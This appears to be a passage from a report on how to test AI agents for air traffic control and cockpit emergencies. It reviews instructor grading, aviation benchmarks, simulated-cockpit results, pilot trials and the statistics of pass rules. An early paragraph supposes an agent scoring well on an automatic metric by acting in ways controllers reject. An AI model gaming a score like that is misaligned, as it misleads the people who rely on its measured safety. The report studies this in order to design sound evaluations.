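Carvell and colleagues argue that automatic scores are not enough, because air traffic control is too complex and good technique is too hard to quantify. Both agents would have received full marks on a count of separation losses. Developers can also learn from the written reports what to change, and instructors can apply the same standard to a rule-based agent, an optimiser or a neural network.

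Pepper and colleagues provide automatic measures in BluebirdDT, including fuel use, the number of clearances, compliance with exit conditions and indicators of assured safety. They consider these measures incomplete because they do not fully capture whether the agent's intentions were appropriate, and they plan to use expert comments to improve them. Developers would train an agent on a proposed score, show the resulting behaviour to controllers, and revise the score if the agent scored well by acting in ways the controllers reject.

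Part of the safety judgement already looks suitable for automation. After each clearance, a program could copy the state of the simulation, stop all further instructions, and run the copy many times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays. If the clearance creates a new conflict in some of these runs, it did not ensure separation. Developers could compare the results with the cases that instructors marked as unsafe. The program would let a tester check thousands of runs for the fault that made both agents fail. Instructors would still be needed, because a safe clearance can still fit badly into the plan for the rest of the traffic.

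The examination takes a lot of expert time. The agreement check required at least 66 hours of viewing (19 half-hour runs, with seven instructors per run), not counting time spent writing comments. The examination also has to run slowly enough for a person to follow, which loses most of the simulator's speed advantage and led to the shortened planning horizon that Cannon describes.

Instructors may also mark down a good method because it is unfamiliar. Falcon may have lost marks on controlling partly for this reason. How much unfamiliarity matters depends on the agent's job. If a controller has to check its suggestions or take over halfway through, an unfamiliar plan takes longer to understand, and the lower grade reflects a real disadvantage. Safe but unusual paths would matter less for a system that worked without a controller.

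### From Medway to other sectors

The instructors designed Medway, the invented sector used in the course, to reflect a range of en route environments. It covers the three basic kinds of conflict: one aircraft catching up with another, two aircraft on crossing tracks, and two meeting head-on. These conflicts also occur in other sectors, so a failure in Medway is a good reason to expect failures elsewhere. A fault such as Hawk's habit of relying on exact predictions would probably be more dangerous in a real sector, where predictions are less accurate.

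A tester would learn much less from a pass. An agent that failed one exercise in five would still pass three independent ones 51 per cent of the time. The three exercises also share the same routes and procedures, so they are closer to one sample of airspace than to three. Hawk was probably tested on the same three exercises in August as in January, so its August result does not show how it would do on new ones.

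The coordination grade may not apply to real sectors. Every exit level in the course is meant to be achievable, and Hawk's coordination was graded satisfactory in August without Hawk having to renegotiate a level. In a real sector, an aircraft may be too heavy to reach the agreed level in time, or other traffic may be in the way, and the controller then has to negotiate another level with the next sector. A rule that strongly favours the original exit level helped in Medway but could produce late or awkward climbs where that level is no longer practical.

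Area Basic is an early stage of training, and human trainees must train further before they can earn a unit endorsement. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, but they are comparing it with a trainee at this early stage, and it still lacks the most important competency. Even a full pass would be a reason to test Hawk in other sectors, not to trust it there.

Published results so far cover only Hawk and Falcon, although Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents built with BluebirdDT. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) says that the project's planning agent will take the examination, but gives no result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study for discussing how to assure AI systems, describes a hypothetical future in which an agent has passed and is starting a supervised trial in a real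 London sector. It also raises the question of whether the examination needs changes for learned agents. An instructor can ask a trainee why they gave a clearance, but it isn't clear what would count as an answer from a neural network.

NATS cannot publish the examination exercises, which are its intellectual property, so outside laboratories cannot repeat the test. Carvell and colleagues promised an open sector of similar fidelity, with hand-made and automatically generated exercises. Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, the public version of the simulator, now offers simple artificial sectors and a competition for agent developers. However, a laboratory that wants grades like Hawk's must still recruit controllers to watch the runs.

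## Testing cockpit assistants on emergencies and across aircraft types

Tests of a cockpit assistant, unlike the NATS examination, have to vary the aircraft and the emergency. Testers can't start an engine fire in flight, so most of the evidence comes from written questions, recorded flights and simulated cockpits, which are practical to use on many models. Trials with pilots are more realistic, but each covers only a few situations.

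### Questions and predictions

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 language models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation operations. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 82.7 per cent right in June 2026. Aviation professionals who answered some of the questions at a conference scored around 95 per cent, though the sample was small and informal.

About half of the questions concern work on the ground at airports. The test's documentation, Inspect Evals' *Pre-Flight*, gives an example in which an airport has to clear snow from four parking stands, one at a time, between departures and arrivals. Solving it takes some planning, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model can handle an engine fire. Brooker and Hughes deliberately left out safety-critical functions.

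Across 31 of the models, the average failure rate was about 23 per cent on both airport ground operations and international rules, but 53 per cent on US regulations. Part of the gap comes from mistakes in the answer key. Brooker and Hughes corrected two answers after noticing that nearly every model had chosen the same option marked wrong, and that this option matched the regulation better. They have flagged a few more for review.

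On another question, nearly all the models did get the answer wrong. An airport manual requires a safety cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft, but they chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice elsewhere.

In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how an aircraft will move. They recorded 53 flights in two light aircraft, a Diamond DA40 and a Cessna 172N, and cut the recordings into 708 segments. Each segment belongs to one of the nine phases of an airfield circuit, which consist of five straight legs and the four transitions between them. The researchers gave 41 models the recent flight data and had them predict the aircraft's next position and attitude (its pitch and bank angles).

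The best language model had an average error of 9.5. FlightPatchNet, a program built for this kind of forecast, had an error of 7.0 in a smaller comparison. The language models' errors were between 7 and 10 in cruise and descent but rose above 13 in climb and approach, where height, speed and configuration change together. FlightPatchNet's errors stayed below 8 in those phases. Wu and colleagues give the error as a single number without a unit, so it can't be converted into feet or degrees. They also don't report separate results for the DA40 and the Cessna. Separate results would not have isolated the effect of aircraft type, because the DA40 flew visual circuits and the Cessna flew instruction flights.

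Wu and colleagues combine accuracy and instruction-following in one score, which can hide serious faults. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, produced valid values only 0.7 per cent of the time. It still scored 70 out of 100 for following instructions, because it filled in every field in the right format.

These tests can rule out a model that lacks basic knowledge or predicts a climb badly, but a good score is weak evidence that the model can carry out a procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from flight manuals, regulations and aircraft handbooks, and on emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Qwen3.5-397B answered about as many questions correctly as deepseek-v4-pro, but succeeded in 18.7 per cent of its emergency runs, compared with 46.1 per cent for deepseek-v4-pro.

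### A cockpit that responds to actions

In this simulated cockpit, the model acts as the pilot monitoring. The captain describes the problem once, then flies the aircraft and says nothing else. Yuan and colleagues left the flying to the captain partly because PilotBench had found that models were weak in climb and approach.

The model can read gauges and warnings, and it can read and set switches and levers. Other states, such as whether an engine is on fire, are hidden, and the model cannot change them directly. It has to set the right controls, sometimes in the right order, and a rule in the simulator then puts the fire out and clears the warning.

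The rules and goals come from each aircraft's Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), the manufacturer's manual with the procedures for that type. So do the safety constraints, of which there are three kinds:

- Some settings are always forbidden, such as feathering the propeller of a working engine (turning its blades edge-on to the airflow).
- Others are forbidden under certain conditions, such as restoring electrical power before a fire is out.
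- A few must come early, such as setting the best glide speed after an engine failure.

The simulator carries out a forbidden action without telling the model that it has broken a rule, and the violation stays on the record even if the model later reverses the action.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 12 scenario templates, six for the Cessna 172S, which has one engine and fixed landing gear, and six for the Piper PA-44-180 Seminole, which has two engines, retractable gear and propellers that can be feathered. They varied the starting state and the branch of the procedure to turn the templates into 73 tasks with 259 safety constraints. They checked that a reference solution passed every task and that a program that did nothing scored zero on the goals.

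They then ran 12 models three times on each task, for 2,628 runs. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal and breaks no safety constraint. The table shows the two most successful models and the least successful one.

| Measure | GPT-5.6-sol | gemini-3.5-flash | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 72.6% | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| Runs with no safety violation, finished or not | 97.3% | 99.5% | 79.9% |
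| Average share of goals met, counting zero if a critical one was missed | 93.5% | 84.9% | 49.3% |
| Tasks that succeeded in all three runs | 53.4% | 42.5% | 2.7% |
| Settings that were redundant, needlessly reversed or retried unchanged | 16.8% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

A model that did almost nothing would break few rules, so the safety figures should be read alongside the success rate. Gemini had the best safety record of the three models, though 40 per cent of its runs were safe but incomplete.

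In 1,068 of the 1,604 failed runs, the model met all the critical goals but did not finish the procedure. Another 516 runs missed at least one critical goal, and the other 20 met every goal but broke a safety constraint. A captain who goes through the checklist afterwards would probably find a missed step, but one who has left the checklist to the assistant might not.

The same model often passed and failed the same task. This happened in 268 of the 876 pairs of model and task, or 30.6 per cent. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps appeared in another run of the same task, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of those omissions. A tester who ran each emergency only once could easily have approved a model that would fail the next time. (How many runs are enough is a statistical question.)

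### One electrical fire, step by step

Yuan and colleagues describe a run in which deepseek-v4-pro had to handle an electrical fire in the Cessna. The handbook procedure is to cut off the fire's electricity and air first, and to restore power only once the fire is out.

| Procedure from the handbook | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Turn the standby battery off | Left it armed |
| Turn the master switch off | Did so |
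| Close the vents and turn off cabin heat and air | Did so |
| Use the fire extinguisher | Did so |
| Turn off the avionics and the remaining electrical loads | Did so |
| Check that the fire warning has gone | Read the warning, which was still on |
| Open the vents | Opened them with the fire still burning |
| Turn the master switch and avionics back on | Did so with the fire still burning |
| Finish | Ended the run with the warning on |

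The model's error began at its tenth turn, when it wrote that the standby battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". In the simulator, the fire cannot go out while that battery is armed. The model then checked the warning panel five times and got the same fire warning each time. It also read that the battery was armed, but carried on. It dismissed the warning, writing that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things". It broke the safety constraints five times by opening the vents and restoring power.

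The model would have scored fairly high on the number of steps completed. But one missed step made later, otherwise correct actions dangerous. The model had several chances to detect the problem, and a person watching the warning panel might well have caught it.

In another run of the same scenario family, the model made the opposite mistake and left the standby battery off while restoring power, on the grounds that the battery "was part of the electrical fire procedure". The model could recall that the battery was part of the procedure but did not reliably set it to the right position at the right time.

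The simulated fire keeps burning as long as the standby battery is armed, whereas in a real Cessna that would depend on where the fault is. The handbook still requires the crew to turn the battery off, since they usually can't see the fault.

### Where general knowledge conflicts with the handbook

Yuan and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the 557 failed runs of four models. In 39 per cent of these runs, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. Some reasons came up in at least three of the four models, and these shared reasons clustered in four scenario families.

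| Emergency | The handbook's instruction | What the models did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Keep the vents closed until the fire is out | Opened them early | To clear the smoke |
| Voltage fault, Cessna | Switch off the first avionics supply | Left it on | The crew needs radio and navigation |
| Engine fire, Piper | Open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
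| Propeller overspeed, Piper | Reduce power and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The propeller's speed control had failed |

All four reasons sound sensible, and a pilot who had not studied the handbook might accept them.

The four families of handbook conflicts contain 20 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on them and in 80 per cent on 20 comparison tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. Across the 12 models, those with an overall success rate 10 percentage points higher tended to score about 4 points higher on the handbook conflicts and about 14 points higher on the comparison tasks.

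GPT-5.6-sol was not among the four models whose reasoning the researchers read, so it may have failed for other reasons. Half of the 20 tasks are electrical fires, and that procedure involves more than 20 settings in the example above, so its length may explain part of the difficulty. Still, general improvements in language models seem likely to fix forgotten steps sooner than they fix confident departures from one aircraft's handbook.

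Yuan and colleagues gave the models weather, performance data and regulations, but neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a checklist tool, so the models had to recall the procedures from training. A real assistant could normally look up the relevant handbook pages, and newer models than these 12 now exist. The success rates therefore measure what models from mid-2026 could do from memory, and an assistant built today with the handbook loaded could do much better.

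The simulated cockpit is also easier than a real flight in some ways. Nothing changes unless the model sets a control, so a fire does not spread while the model generates a response. The captain never interrupts, asks a question or moves a switch.

### Cessna and Piper compared

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, all 12 models did better on the Piper than on the Cessna, with average success rates of 49 and 29 per cent. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 79 per cent of the time on the Piper and 66 per cent on the Cessna. Yuan and colleagues do not report these overall rates, which are calculated from their results for each template. The Piper's higher rates are surprising at first, since it has more systems to manage and the model has to identify which engine has failed.

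Much of the difference comes from the choice of emergencies. Ten of the 36 Cessna tasks are electrical fires, and nine of the 12 models failed every run of those tasks. The Piper's 37 tasks include none. Excluding the electrical fires raises the Cessna average to 38 per cent and removes almost half of the gap.

The comparison also changes from one emergency to another. These are the success rates for four kinds of emergency that both aircraft share, at least roughly:

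| Emergency | GPT-5.6-sol, Cessna | GPT-5.6-sol, Piper | gemini-3.5-flash, Cessna | gemini-3.5-flash, Piper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fire in flight | 100% | 8% | 100% | 67% |
| Alternator or voltage fault | 42% | 93% | 25% | 80% |
| Engine failure in flight | 73% | 97% | 100% | 86% |
| Engine failure at take-off | 33% | 91% | 83% | 73% |

All 12 models handled engine fires better in the Cessna and alternator faults better in the Piper. On engine failures, GPT-5.6-sol did better in the Piper and Gemini did better in the Cessna. An operator with both aircraft would need to know which emergency to expect before picking a model from these results.

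Yuan and colleagues warn that the pairs do not isolate the effect of the aircraft. The procedures also differ. For an engine failure in flight, the Cessna task is to restart the engine, while the Piper task is to shut it down and fly on the other one. Some groups also contain very few tasks. The Cessna engine fire group has only two, so 100 per cent means six successful runs.

To isolate the effect of aircraft type, a tester could look for single steps on which two handbooks differ. If one handbook requires flaps up for take-off and another requires them slightly extended, the tester can keep the weather, runway and question the same and change only the aircraft. An assistant that gives the same answer for both is wrong for one of them. This test covers much less than a full emergency, but the tester would know what caused a failure.

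### Trials with pilots

Testing a model alone in a simulated cockpit cannot show whether a pilot will notice its mistakes or have time to read its advice. Four recent trials tested pilots and assistants together.

| Trial | Pilots | Aircraft | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS, autumn 2025 | 21 commercial pilots | Cockpit simulator | Taxi and take-off, cruise, arrival |
| DARWIN, May 2025 | 4 test pilots | Pipistrel Panthera, in flight | Drowsy or incapacitated pilot, ill passenger |
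| Stanford and US Air Force | 24 student test pilots | Learjet 25, in flight | Two scenarios with system failures |
| MIT | 23 volunteers | Beech G36, simulated | Two take-offs from one mountain airport |

In *A Pilot Study*, an MIT paper, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues asked pilots to fly a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 out of Telluride, Colorado, on a very hot day. One group had a voice chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, which could retrieve passages from the aircraft's manuals. The other had LISA, which monitored the flight data and gave short, unprompted warnings based on past accident reports. Neither group knew which system the researchers had built.

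In the first scenario, the engine was turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the only correct response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, but the pilot had to choose the runway that led away from a box canyon, despite a tailwind, and keep the flaps up. All the pilots with LISA climbed out safely, though some may have needed a second attempt, which the rules allowed. Only four of the 11 pilots with the chatbot climbed out safely.

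Nine of those 11 didn't use the chatbot in the second scenario, apparently because they had lost trust in it. The other two asked it about flaps, got the wrong setting, and crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but the G36 handbook required them up in those conditions. The chatbot had access to the right manuals, so giving an assistant the handbook doesn't guarantee that its answers will follow the handbook.

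The wrong advice was probably not the only cause of those two crashes, because five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot also crashed. With nine pilots ignoring the chatbot, the second scenario mostly compares LISA with no assistance. Claude 3 Opus is also several generations old, and a current model might well answer the flap question correctly.

The scenarios also suited LISA because they recreate two real accidents, and LISA draws on reports from the same US accident investigators. Arnold and colleagues don't report removing those two accidents from its material. If the reports were included, the result shows that LISA can warn of a known danger, but not that it would recognise a new one. A fair test would use accidents that happened after the latest report in its collection, at other airports and in other aircraft.

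In the JARVIS trial, each pilot flew all three situations both with and without the assistant, AIR-DA. DLR (2025) recorded where the pilots looked, what they decided, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood the situation. Having each pilot fly under both conditions reduces the effect of differences in skill between pilots. But a pilot will handle a situation better the second time, so half of the pilots should start with the assistant and half without it.

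AIR-DA also did a different job in each phase, following the controller's instructions during taxi and take-off, supporting decisions in cruise, and helping to prepare the arrival. If it proves to help more in cruise than on arrival, the reason could be the phase or the job. DLR described the trial before analysing the data. According to CORDIS, the project aims to bring AIR-DA to technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory, so it has probably not been tried on a wide range of aircraft yet.

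The Stanford assistant runs on a tablet and searches checklists and manuals when a pilot reports a problem such as a warning light. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Stanford prototype that was connected to a flight simulator and also used live flight data and weather. For the flight trial, the researchers chose failures that are hard to diagnose and compared flights with and without the assistant. They reserved cascading failures for a moving simulator on the ground because these are too dangerous to attempt in the air. The team was still analysing the results when Beach reported on the work in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*. Test pilots are trained to assess unfamiliar equipment, so an ordinary crew might use the assistant less well.

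DARWIN's emergencies were medical, and the aircraft was working normally. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes a system that gave a drowsy pilot stronger alerts and took over some tasks. When the pilot was incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. When a passenger was ill, it could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control. These functions depend less on the aircraft's handbook than the response to an engine fire does, so they may transfer more easily to other types, although an automatic landing has to suit the aircraft.

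DLR's *DARWIN* reports that the flights confirmed the system's ability to reduce workload and improve awareness. Four flights can show that the system works in a real cockpit, but are too few to show how often it fails. In an interim report before the flights, CORDIS noted that the system's predictions of pilot workload were accurate along a planned route but needed more work for changes of plan and multitasking, both of which emergencies usually involve.

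Each of these trials used a single aircraft or cockpit simulator, so none can show whether pilots would catch an assistant's mistakes after moving to another type. Researchers could extend the MIT design to test this with little extra work, since its pilots already spent ten minutes in a simulated Cessna 172 to get used to the controls. The pilots could fly scored take-offs in both aircraft, in conditions where the two handbooks require different flap settings. Researchers could then count how often the assistant gives the wrong setting and how often the pilot accepts it.

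## Deciding from the results whether the assistant is proficient everywhere

In the simulated cockpit tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs overall, but its success rate in individual scenario families ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. These are five of the twelve families:

| Scenario family | Successful runs | Success rate | True rates that fit the result |
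|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fire, Cessna | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| Engine failure in flight, Piper | 35 of 36 | 97% | 85–100% |
| Electrical fire, Cessna | 14 of 30 | 47% | 28–66% |
| Landing gear failure, Piper | 4 of 9 | 44% | 14–79% |
| Engine fire, Piper | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0–38% |

The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the number of runs as if all runs were independent. Repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real intervals are probably wider.

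The number of runs matters as much as the rate, and it takes far fewer runs to rule an assistant out than to approve one. The model scored best on Cessna engine fires, with six out of six, but a model with a true rate of 80 per cent would also get that score about a quarter of the time. For Piper engine fires, twelve runs are enough to reject the model, because even a true rate of 38 per cent would be unacceptable.

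The overall score also depends on how many tasks the researchers wrote for each family. If all twelve families count equally, GPT-5.6-sol's score falls from 72.6 to 65.6 per cent. The same change puts GLM-5.2 about one point ahead of GLM-5.1, which leads by seven points when every task counts equally. Neither weighting reflects how often pilots face these emergencies.

### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
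|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ w · p over all families | How often does it succeed in this mix of situations? |
| Worst-family score | Smallest p | How good is it where it is weakest? |
| Held-out gap | Average on seen scenarios − average on held-out ones | How much worse is it on scenarios that played no part in its development? |
| All-runs success rate, pass^k | Average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k) | How often would it succeed k times out of k on the same task? |

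Here p is the success rate in a family and w is that family's share of the cases. The pass^k measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents. The tester runs each task n times and counts c successes, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from those c. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, pass^3 for that task is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 47 per cent. Cubing the 80 per cent success rate instead gives 51 per cent, and this shortcut overestimates on average when there are few runs.

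The worst-family score has the opposite bias. Suppose an assistant has a true success rate of 90 per cent in each of twelve families, and the tester runs each family ten times. More than half the time, the worst family will score 70 per cent or lower through bad luck alone. A tester should run the worst family again before deciding that it is a real weakness.

The held-out gap is a practical counterpart to the generalisation limit in EASA's *Concept Paper*. It needs to be read alongside the scores themselves, because an assistant that scores 60 per cent on seen scenarios and 59 per cent on held-out ones performs poorly despite its small gap.

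### The same assistant in a different mix

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 99 per cent of routine cases and 70 per cent of disrupted ones, such as those with closed airspace or a storm on the main route. Its average depends on how common disruption is:

```
disruption in 10% of cases:  0.9 · 99% + 0.1 · 70% = 96.1%
disruption in 50% of cases:  0.5 · 99% + 0.5 · 70% = 84.5%
```

The assistant is the same in both lines. If the requirement is an average of 95 per cent, it passes until disruption reaches about 14 per cent of cases, so it could pass on a year's traffic and fail on a stormy month's. Its worst-family score is 70 per cent whatever the share of disruption. If a developer publishes the rate for each family, another unit can calculate the average for its own traffic, which would be impossible from "96.1 per cent" alone.

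### How many clean runs are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05     so     n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
```

This gives 29 clean runs for a limit of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, takes the limit after n clean runs to be about 3/n. So 300 runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent.

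To make the same claim about each of twelve families, the tester needs about 3,600 clean runs, 300 per family. Drawing them from ordinary traffic would not be enough, because a family that makes up one case in 200 would get about 18 runs, which only rules out failure rates above 15 per cent. At BluebirdDT's 36 seconds per scenario, one computer could finish the full set in a day and a half.

Requiring no failures at all is hard on good assistants. One with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than the limit, would get through 299 runs cleanly 74 per cent of the time. Its chance of doing so in all twelve families is only 3 per cent. The tester can allow a few failures and add runs to keep the same confidence in the 1 per cent limit:

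| Failures allowed per family | Runs per family | Chance that the good assistant passes all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 91% |

The last row needs 9,276 runs in total, or about four days on one computer. It is worth spending those few days to avoid rejecting a good system, provided the tester chooses the row before starting.

### Success on every attempt

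If every task in the cockpit tests were equally hard for GPT-5.6-sol, a model with its 72.6 per cent success rate would be expected to pass all three runs on about 28 of the 73 tasks (0.726³, or 38 per cent). It actually passed all three on 39 tasks, a pass^3 of 53.4 per cent. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the model's successes are concentrated on some tasks. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs. If it had got the same result on all three runs of each task, pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate of 72.6 per cent.

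Two models with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max each succeeded in about 59 per cent of runs, but Gemini passed all three runs on 42.5 per cent of tasks and Qwen on 50.7 per cent. When Qwen missed a goal or broke a safety constraint, it did so again in another run of the same task 88 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Gemini. A tester is therefore more likely to find Qwen's weaknesses with few runs, while some of Gemini's would appear only in service.

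The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time grows with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 17.6 per cent every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate but second by the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers still report only the average success rate, often from a single run.

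The right value of k in pass^k depends on the job. A controller's assistant that resolves 99 per cent of conflicts, in a sector with 20 a day, would resolve all 20 on 82 per cent of days. A pilot may never face a real engine fire, so the assistant's chance of success on a single attempt matters more to that pilot. For emergencies, pass^k mainly helps the tester tell whether the assistant has a dependable procedure or sometimes gets lucky.

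### Common errors in reading the results

Scores are easy to misread when scenarios differ in difficulty. An assistant might resolve 95 per cent of conflicts in one sector and 85 per cent in another, while experienced controllers in the same simulator resolve 99 and 86 per cent. The second sector is harder for the controllers too, and the assistant's score is closer to theirs there. The held-out gap can be misread in the same way if the held-out scenarios happen to be harder.

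A tester comparing two versions of an assistant can avoid the problem by giving both the same scenarios with the same random events. Suppose that in 500 scenarios the new version alone succeeds in 18 and the old version alone in 6. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds in any of those 24 scenarios, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *ANI-Gamut* plans to use on replayed faults.

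Near-copies can make a test look much larger than it is. If 300 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten slight variations each, and the variations always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Usually the variations agree only partly, and the limit falls between these two figures. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals and widens its margins of error to account for the similarity between them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) averages the results for each scenario's variations and counts the scenario once.

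A tester who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any assistant pass. The choice of mark can also change which assistant looks best. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by how many tasks they passed in all three runs, with a pass mark of 0.75 for each run. Raising the mark to 0.80 barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but raising it to 0.90 changed it more (0.74). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

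Restarting the test has a similar effect. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developers make a trivial change after each failure and start again, they have a better than even chance of a clean set within 14 attempts. The tester should therefore report every attempt and decide in advance what counts as a failure. In the radiology study, the researchers counted a refusal or an exhausted computing budget as a failed task and logged every retry after a technical fault.

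Combining safety and efficiency in one score can rank the more dangerous assistant higher. Suppose assistant A keeps aircraft separated in 99.9 per cent of runs and scores 80 for efficiency, while assistant B keeps them separated in 98 per cent and scores 90. With equal weights, B averages 94 and A about 90, although B loses separation 20 times as often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason and treats it as a hard constraint.

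### Choosing a pass rule

The strictest common rule is that the assistant must meet the standard in every family. This matches the definition of proficiency and protects people in rare emergencies, which would hardly affect an average. It also shows developers where the assistant fell short. But the result depends on how the scenarios are divided into families. If an assistant fails 6 of 20 runs with closed airspace, a developer can merge those 20 runs with 980 routine runs without failures and report a failure rate of 0.6 per cent. The tester should therefore fix the families in advance, with advice from controllers or pilots. Very narrow families are also a problem, because each new one needs several hundred more runs.

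A weighted average has a good precedent in aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers test the systems that warn airline pilots of an imminent collision. They simulate encounters drawn from a statistical model of real traffic and calculate the risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. In simulations, the ratio for TCAS, the standard system on airliners, is about one-eighth when one of the two aircraft has it. The regulator is concerned here with the total number of collisions, so a system that prevents most of them is worth having even if it helps little in some unusual encounters.

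This argument is weaker for a controller's assistant. TCAS is a last resort after other protections have failed, whereas the alternative to the assistant is a trained controller who may handle the unusual case well. If the assistant does worse than the controller in one family of scenarios, better results elsewhere do not help the aircraft in that family. The average suits delay, fuel and the number of instructions better, because a small loss on one flight can reasonably be traded for a gain on others.

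Experts can catch faults that no metric measures, such as those that made Hawk and Falcon fail on safety in the examination by Carvell and colleagues. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* also lists interpretability among the qualities that instructors will judge. But watching 300 half-hour runs in each of twelve families would take one instructor 1,800 hours, and instructors don't always agree.

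For an assistant that proposes solutions to a controller, a combination of methods seems best. The assistant would have to meet the safety limit in every family, and evaluators would use a weighted average to choose between assistants that do. Instructors would review a random sample of runs from each family, plus the runs in which aircraft came closest to each other. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, so an assistant that issues clearances itself would need a lower failure limit.

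The rule also needs an "unresolved" outcome besides pass and fail. Six successes in six tests are too few to approve an assistant for Cessna engine fires, but they give no reason to reject it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems in which an unresolved claim must never count as safe. The unit could run more tests or keep the assistant out of that family of scenarios until it has enough evidence.

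### How far simulation can go

The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for such rates by running it in real time. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait about 10 billion hours for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

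Fast simulation removes much of this obstacle. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that 4.61 million tests without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate of one in a million with 99 per cent confidence. Its simple test program ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, so all of them would take four hours. Air traffic scenarios are much slower. If each takes 36 seconds, the 3 billion failure-free runs needed for a rate of one in a billion would take a thousand computers over three years, which is expensive but no longer unrealistic.

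The simulator's accuracy is a harder limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once computers make huge numbers of tests feasible, doubts about the test environment and the program that marks the results become more important. Suppose the simulator omits or misrepresents something in one real situation in 10,000, such as an aircraft with a radio failure. The assistant might fail in all of those situations, so no number of clean runs can by itself show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000.

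Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then adjusting the results for their true frequency. Suppose one pilot in 1,000 responds very late, and the tester raises this to one in two. In 10,000 runs, 5,000 have a late response, and the assistant fails in 50 of those, or 1 per cent. Because only one pilot in 1,000 actually responds that late, these failures add one in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. Ordinary simulation would need 100,000 runs on average to produce one such failure.

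But the other 5,000 runs, with normal responses and no failures, only rule out a failure rate above about 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimate. The estimate of one in 100,000 is therefore sound only if the tester has other grounds for believing that failures happen only when a response is late. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the chosen conditions don't cover all the ways a system fails. Newer versions search for several kinds of failure at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates down to one in 100,000 on numerical examples whose answers the researchers could check.

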